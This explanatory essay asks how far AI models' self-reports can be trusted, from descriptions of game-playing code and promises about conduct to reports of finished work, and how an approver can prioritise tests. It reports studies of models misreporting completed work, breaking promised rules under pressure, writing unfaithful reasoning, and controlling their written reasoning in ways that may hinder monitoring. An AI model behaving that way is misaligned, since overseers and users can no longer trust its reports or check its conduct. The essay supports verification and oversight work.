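Written reasoning didn't make the summaries more reliable either. When Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before summarizing documents it disagreed with, the share of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3%, partly because it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. The effect may be much smaller for a retreat rule, because many of the documents concerned health misinformation or social bias, which models learn to handle cautiously. Another limitation is that GPT-4o is an old model.

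Anthropic tested newer models by having one model probe another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model score the results. One score covered "unfaithful thinking", meaning reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the final output. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this score than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

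Someone who has the game program often doesn't need to rely on the model's stated reasons. If a model writes that its scouts raid workers because the opponent's economy is weak, a tester can check whether the raids happen and whether they help. The model's actual reason for coding the raids may stay unknown, but it doesn't affect how the program plays.

### Promises about conduct

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested promises about future behaviour with three models acting as workplace assistants in 12 regulated fields. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a situation with several options, only some of which followed the rules. Most versions of the situation added pressure, such as urgency, a manager's demands, or an argument that the rule didn't matter. After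 the model chose, they challenged its decision in a follow-up message.

A judge model rated each promise from 1 to 5 and checked the final choice. Every promise in all 5,760 runs scored at least 4, which stood for a strong commitment. These are the results for the standard set-up, with about 480 runs per model:

| Model | Average strength of promise | Runs that broke it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
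| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% | 1.1% to 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% | 3.1% to 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% | 3.9% to 8.9% |

The models kept their promises in at least 93% of these runs, but the promises were almost useless for predicting which runs would end in a violation, because those runs began with the same strong commitment as the rest. The standard prompt described the assistant as committed to the rules and included some memories of resisting pressure. Without this material, Gemma's violation rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, but its promises stayed strong.

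The opening question was very general, and Kang and colleagues note that asking about the specific rule might have produced more varied answers. They also cite an analysis of 345,000 agent runs by 80 models, in which the models' self-reported traits only weakly matched their behaviour.

Writing a program removes part of this problem, because a working retreat rule runs as written however the match is going. The description is a claim about existing code, which is much easier to check than a promise about future behavior.

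### Whether the errors go together

Some of Anthropic's results support the view that these self-reports are separate. In simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. But under pressure it was less honest than recent Claude models, and it more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false when the harm seemed low. This is only one model, however, and a difference between two models can't show how the errors relate across many.

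Other evidence suggests that training affects reporting in ways that have little to do with skill. In the overclaiming study, the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as the weaker ones to mislead users about an incomplete review. Zahraei and colleagues tested Tulu-3 70B, an open model, before and after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On safety topics, the share of its summaries that were faithful to documents it disagreed with fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The model could read the documents equally well both times.

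A false strategy description is therefore a good reason to check the same model's reports of finished work more carefully. Both are claims about files and tests, and the same tendency to overstate could make both false. A false description is much weaker evidence that the model's reports of its reasons or inner states are wrong. Those reports call for caution anyway, because they have problems of their own and nobody has shown that they are more reliable when a model describes its code accurately.

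### Learning about the program, the model's skill or its honesty

How carefully a reader needs to check a description depends on what they want to learn from it. Someone who only wants to know what the program does can test the claims they plan to rely on and ignore the rest. If the description says units retreat and they don't, that reader doesn't need to know whether the model forgot the rule, broke it or invented it.

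To judge the model's competence, we need several programs and must know whether the model wrote each description before or after the code. Code that leaves out a planned tactic suggests weak coding, while a false summary of good code suggests weak reading. Even 20 programs give only a rough estimate. If 3 of them lack a tactic from their plans, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so the model could be very careful or rather careless.

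Judging honesty is harder still, because the checker has to know what information the model had. The record of the model's work is a good place to start. If the model reports that it tested the retreat but the record contains no such test, the report is false whatever the code does. That doesn't prove the model meant to mislead. As with the deliberately deceptive programs discussed earlier, the checker would need to see what the model wrote in its reasoning, or whether its errors change depending on who will read the report.

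### Approving a program from its description

Suppose someone has to approve a program for a tournament and has time to read only the description, plus perhaps ten minutes for tests. A sensible order comes from weighing how likely each claim is to be false, how much harm an error would do, and how long the test takes:

value of a test per minute = chance the claim is false × cost if it is false ÷ minutes needed

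These figures are invented, and they assume that the test would catch the error and that someone would fix it:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Matches lost per 100 if false | Minutes to test | Matches saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn finishes within the time limit | 5% | 100 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Units retreat below 40% health | 20% | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The program plays aggressively early on | 30% | 1 | 10 | 0.03 |

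The time limit comes first, even though that claim is the least likely to be false, because a program that breaks the limit could forfeit every match. Style matters less, since a program that is less aggressive than its description may play just as well. Vague claims about style are also slow to test, and anyone who watches a match will get an impression of the style anyway. Limits and safety conditions often matter only in rare situations, so a program can look fine in several matches and still lack them.

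Evidence from software supports putting conditions near the top. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* sorts 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted after users challenged them. In 20.9%, there was some condition under which the code didn't do what the agent had promised. Another 32.4% overstated how complete or correct the work was. Unchallenged claims could be different, but these were errors that users cared about.

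In one case, which closely resembles the retreat that never happens, an agent reported that its code filtered certain sessions out of a list. The filter existed and the tests passed, but under one condition an earlier `return` skipped the step that gave the filter its data. In another case, an agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still sent its own limit of 100. Both descriptions would have seemed right to someone who checked only that the new code existed.

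Before testing anything, the approver should confirm that the description belongs to the version being approved. One agent in the same study reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered an older version. Comparing version numbers takes seconds, and a mismatch is a reason to doubt every other claim.

The tests can be short. To check the time limit, the approver can run a crowded battle, where each turn takes the most calculation, and look at the slowest turn. To check the retreat, two staged positions are enough, one just above the threshold and one just below it. It also helps to ask the model to separate its results from what it hasn't tested, as in "units retreated in 50 of 50 open positions; retreat near walls is untested". The approver can then use the remaining minutes to test those cases, or decide that they don't matter.

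If the record of the model's work is available, another model can narrow the search for unfaithful claims. When asked only to find such claims, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were right. When it checked claims one by one for the common types of error, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were right. The second method still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so the approver should test the most important limits whether or not the model flags them.

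If a safety claim fails its test, the approver should send the program back and treat the rest of the description as unchecked, since false claims often come in groups. Passing a test confirms only the claim tested. When there is no time for tests, it is safer to approve the program only for uses where a missing safeguard would do little harm, such as practice matches, or to have the game engine enforce the limit. For example, an engine that cuts off every turn at the time limit can stop a slow program from holding up the tournament, even if the program's description is wrong.
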